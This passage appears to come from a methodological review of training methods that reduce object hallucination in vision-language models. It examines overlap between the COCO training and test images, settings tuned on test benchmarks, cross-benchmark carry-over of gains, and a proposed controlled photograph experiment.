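Training errors can reasonably resemble test errors. POPE targets objects that often appear together because models mistakenly report one when only the other is present, and a training method should target this mistake too. The resemblance becomes a problem if people take a lower hallucination score to mean fewer errors of every kind, including errors about unusual objects, colours and positions.

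### Do the training images include test images?

CHAIR and POPE usually take their photographs from COCO's 2014 validation set. The 2014 and 2017 editions of COCO contain the same photographs but divide them differently. Voxel51's software documentation pages, *coco 2014* and *coco 2017*, list 82,783 training and 40,504 validation images for the 2014 edition and 118,287 and 5,000 for the 2017 edition, a total of 123,287 in each.

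At most 5,000 of the 40,504 images in COCO's 2014 validation set are outside the 2017 training set, so at least 35,504 of them (88%) are in it. If 500 test photographs were picked at random from the validation set, about 438 would also be in the training set.

This matters because TinyLLaVA Factory's *Prepare Datasets*, a guide to training models like LLaVA, tells users to download the 2017 training set for LLaVA's COCO images. But that set may contain many photographs that LLaVA's training examples never use. LLaVA's project page describes a test on "30 unseen images". What appears to be a copy of this test, posted on the data-sharing site Hugging Face with a link to Liu and colleagues' paper, uses files from the 2014 validation set. LLaVA's developers therefore probably kept at least some of the validation set out of the instruction data, which also supplies APASI-Base's photographs.

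The usual test images may thus overlap with APASI-Base's training images and with the Visual Genome photographs that APASI-Scaled adds, but this is unconfirmed. Lu and colleagues have released their self-injected data, so another team could check for overlap. It would need to compare the images themselves, since two collections can store the same photograph under different names.

Even if some training images also appear in the benchmark, APASI gives the model little opportunity to memorise correct answers, because it uses no labels and the better response in each training pair is the model's own description, errors included. CHAIR-DPO carries more risk because its detector lists the objects in every training image. If those images included test photographs, the pairs would contain information about the correct answers.

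AMBER provides a partial check because its photographs come from Unsplash and COCO's 2014 test set. COCO's 2014 and 2017 editions have the same total number of training and validation images, so the 2017 training set probably contains none of the 2014 test images. APASI-Base's gain on AMBER is therefore unlikely to come from photographs it saw in training.

Models can also hallucinate about photographs they were trained on. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues took 500 photographs from COCO's 2017 training set and covered one object in each with a black patch. They asked whether the object was present, with and without the patch. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered yes for 95.4% of the visible objects, but correctly answered no for only 49.0% of the covered ones. They conclude that models hallucinate more on images seen in training. However, the main results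 don't include unseen photographs with the same kind of patch, so the errors could also come from the surroundings. If a woman and a child are looking at a patch on a table, for example, even a model that wasn't trained on the photograph might answer that there is a laptop.

Researchers can avoid this problem by using different images for training and testing. None of *SARGO*'s 10,000 training photographs appear in its tests. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Adaptively Constraining Information Flow* (2025) tests on 5,000 COCO images that are not in its training set.

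### Settings chosen on the test

Lu and colleagues compared six injection rates on COCO and AMBER, the benchmarks they also used for APASI's final results. They kept the rate with the best scores, 0.2, and don't mention choosing it on a separate set of photographs, so the published scores may be partly luck.

Suppose all six rates worked equally well and their CHAIR-s scores varied independently, with a standard error of 2.2 points. The best of the six would then look about 2.8 points better than it really was. If the scores cover only 63 photographs, as some of the published percentages suggest, it would look seven to eight points better. The real exaggeration is probably smaller because all six models described the same photographs, so their scores would tend to rise and fall together.

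Averaging over the rates removes the advantage of picking the best one:

| Injection rate | Fall in CHAIR-i, COCO | Fall in CHAIR, AMBER |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, the chosen rate | 33% | 23% |
| Average of 0.2 to 0.6 | 21% | 21% |
| Average of all six rates | 16% | 15% |

The gain at the chosen rate is larger on COCO than on AMBER, but the average gains are almost the same. Some of the difference between the two benchmarks may therefore come from choosing a rate that happened to do well on COCO. But 0.2 may really be the best rate, in which case the averages understate what APASI can do. The method improved on both benchmarks at every rate from 0.2 to 0.6, so the choice of rate can't explain the whole gain.

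Other methods have the same problem. Yang, Guo and colleagues compared three confidence thresholds for the object detector in HII-DPO. On Object HalBench, false objects appeared in 7.2%, 4.0% and 9.3% of responses, and the main comparison uses the 4.0% result. SENTINEL, the closest competitor, scored 5.5%, so HII-DPO would have done worse than SENTINEL at either of the other thresholds.

CHAIR-DPO handles this better. Compagnoni and colleagues publish the scores for all three values of β and choose when to stop training by CHAIR-i on 500 examples held out from the training data. This protects against picking a model that happens to score well on the test photographs, but the choice still favours whatever improves CHAIR-i.

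### How far do the gains carry over?

If APASI had only fitted COCO's photographs or labels, its score on AMBER would hardly change. Dividing the percentage fall on AMBER by the fall on COCO gives a simple measure of carry-over, where 1 means that both fell by the same proportion:

| Training | Fall in CHAIR-i, COCO | Fall in CHAIR, AMBER | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| APASI-Base | 33% | 23% | 0.70 |
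| APASI-IACL (three rounds) | 47% | 27% | 0.57 |
| APASI-Scaled | 63% | 55% | 0.88 |
| CHAIR-DPO, β = 0.2 | 74% | 61% | 0.82 |
| SARGO, Qwen3-VL-4B | 44% | 51% | 1.17 |
| SARGO, Qwen3-VL-8B | 41% | 40% | 0.98 |
| SARGO, Gemma3-4B | 49% | 24% | 0.48 |

More than half of APASI's gain on COCO carried over to AMBER in all three versions, which is good evidence that the method doesn't only suit COCO. The gain carried over least in the three-round version, which trained repeatedly on the same 23,000 photographs. This improved its COCO score much more than its AMBER score, as overfitting would. The gain carried over best in the scaled version, which trained on a wider range of photographs.

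But these differences are too uncertain to show whether the training overfit to the benchmark. The sampling error on AMBER alone makes each of the smaller percentages uncertain by about five points, and the COCO scores of the base and three-round versions may come from only 63 photographs. SARGO's carry-over ranges from 0.48 to 1.17 across three models trained with the same method on the same images, none of which were test images, so a value of 0.57 isn't a clear sign of overfitting.

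High carry-over between COCO and AMBER is also limited as evidence. Both benchmarks count false objects in a model's descriptions, so a model that had simply learned to name fewer things could improve on both. Carry-over is evidence against memorised photographs and a narrow fit to COCO's labels, but not against the possibility that the descriptions became shorter or vaguer.

### Tests that resemble the training less

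Yang, Guo and colleagues built a test with about 800 COCO photographs in which they had covered an object that suits the scene, such as a sink in a bathroom or a train on a railway. The test, called MOH, measures how often a model still mentions the covered object. The table compares it with ordinary descriptions on Object HalBench for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Re-Align and mDPO are preference methods that also contrast images:

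| Training | Responses with a false object, Object HalBench | Descriptions naming the covered object, MOH | Fall on Object HalBench | Fall on MOH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 68.6% | | |
| HA-DPO | 37.0% | 63.4% | 30% | 8% |
| Re-Align | 36.2% | 49.0% | 31% | 29% |
| mDPO | 30.7% | 53.2% | 42% | 22% |
| SENTINEL | 5.5% | 38.8% | 90% | 43% |
| HII-DPO | 4.0% | 18.8% | 92% | 73% |

SENTINEL nearly eliminated false objects on Object HalBench, yet it still named the covered object in well over a third of MOH descriptions. A model can therefore have a very low hallucination rate on an ordinary benchmark and still have a strong tendency to rely on the scene. HII-DPO had the lowest rate on MOH, but it was trained on photographs altered in the same way, so MOH isn't an independent test of it.

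MOH may exaggerate the improvements. Yang, Guo and colleagues kept an image only if every model they used for selection, including LLaVA-1.5, had repeatedly named the covered object. Selecting images by a model's mistakes makes that model look worse than it would on a fresh sample, so almost any change to the model would seem to help.

The black-patch test by Li, Zhou and colleagues includes POVID, which also trains on inserted errors. POVID raised the share of covered objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly rejected from 49.0% to 62.8%. The other published scores for POVID are slightly inconsistent, but they imply that the trained model still recognised between 92% and 96% of the visible objects, compared with 95.4% before training. A simple shift towards "no" would probably have lowered that share more. On Object HalBench, however, the share of responses with a false object rose slightly, from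 46.7% to 48.1%, which is the opposite of what overfitting to a benchmark of descriptions would produce. Yang, Guo and colleagues report a much better Object HalBench score for POVID, so this result needs repeating.

For APASI, most of the evidence beyond common objects comes from general tests. Lu and colleagues report gains in MMBench's attribute and relation reasoning categories and in MM-Vet's spatial awareness category, although APASI's training pairs contain no such questions. A narrow fit to CHAIR would not easily explain these gains, but the categories don't measure how often a model invents an attribute or a relation in its own description.

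AMBER's attribute and relation questions would be a more direct test, but Lu and colleagues publish only the combined F1 score. They also report no results for rare objects. OpenCHAIR would be suitable for testing these because it has no fixed list of classes, and DASH-B could add unusual photographs that have misled other models.

### A test that would separate the explanations

A better test would use new photographs. Researchers could photograph 1,000 everyday scenes twice, once with a particular object and once after taking it away. Removing the real object avoids the patches and editing marks that could give the answer away. The objects would form four groups of 250:

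| | Typical of the scene | Unexpected in the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Among COCO's 80 classes | a chair in a living room | a surfboard in a kitchen |
| Outside COCO's classes | a lamp in a living room | a wheelbarrow in a kitchen |

The untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B, APASI-Base and the APASI version with random objects would all describe the photographs. Half the prompts would come from APASI's list, and half would be new, such as "What should I know before walking into this room?" The models would also answer yes-or-no questions about the object, because they rarely invent anything as unexpected as a surfboard in a kitchen when describing a photograph. A few more questions would cover the colours and positions of other things in the scene. People who don't know which model wrote which response would mark the errors. The researchers would fix all settings before looking at any results.

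The most useful measure is how often a model mentions the object when it is there and when it is not. Suppose the untrained model mentions a chair in 60% of the living rooms that have one and 20% of those that don't. A model that left out a third of its mentions at random would mention one in 40% and about 13%, so the ratio would still be three to one. A model that had learned to use the photograph might mention one in 58% and 8%. With 250 scenes in each group, a fall from 20% to 8% would be about four standard errors.

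The ratio could also improve if the model only dropped the last, least reliable part of each description. The researchers should therefore shorten the untrained model's descriptions until it mentions real objects as often as the trained model does, and then compare the false mentions. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation for APASI's gain | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Better use of the photograph | fewer false mentions in every group, with true mentions nearly unchanged |
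| Memory of test photographs | a gain on COCO but not on the new photographs |
| A fit to COCO's classes | a gain for chairs but not for lamps |
| A fit to common pairings | a gain for typical objects but not for unexpected ones |
| A fit to description prompts | a gain with APASI's prompts but not with new prompts or direct questions |
| Shorter or vaguer descriptions | no advantage over the shortened descriptions |
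| Settings chosen on the test | a smaller gain than the published one in every group |

Several of these could be true at once, and comparing the groups would show how much each contributes. CHAIR-DPO would be useful to include because it learns only from COCO's classes, which include chairs but not lamps. If its gain were much larger for chairs than for lamps, that would show the test can detect fitting to the class list, and a similar gap for APASI should be interpreted the same way.
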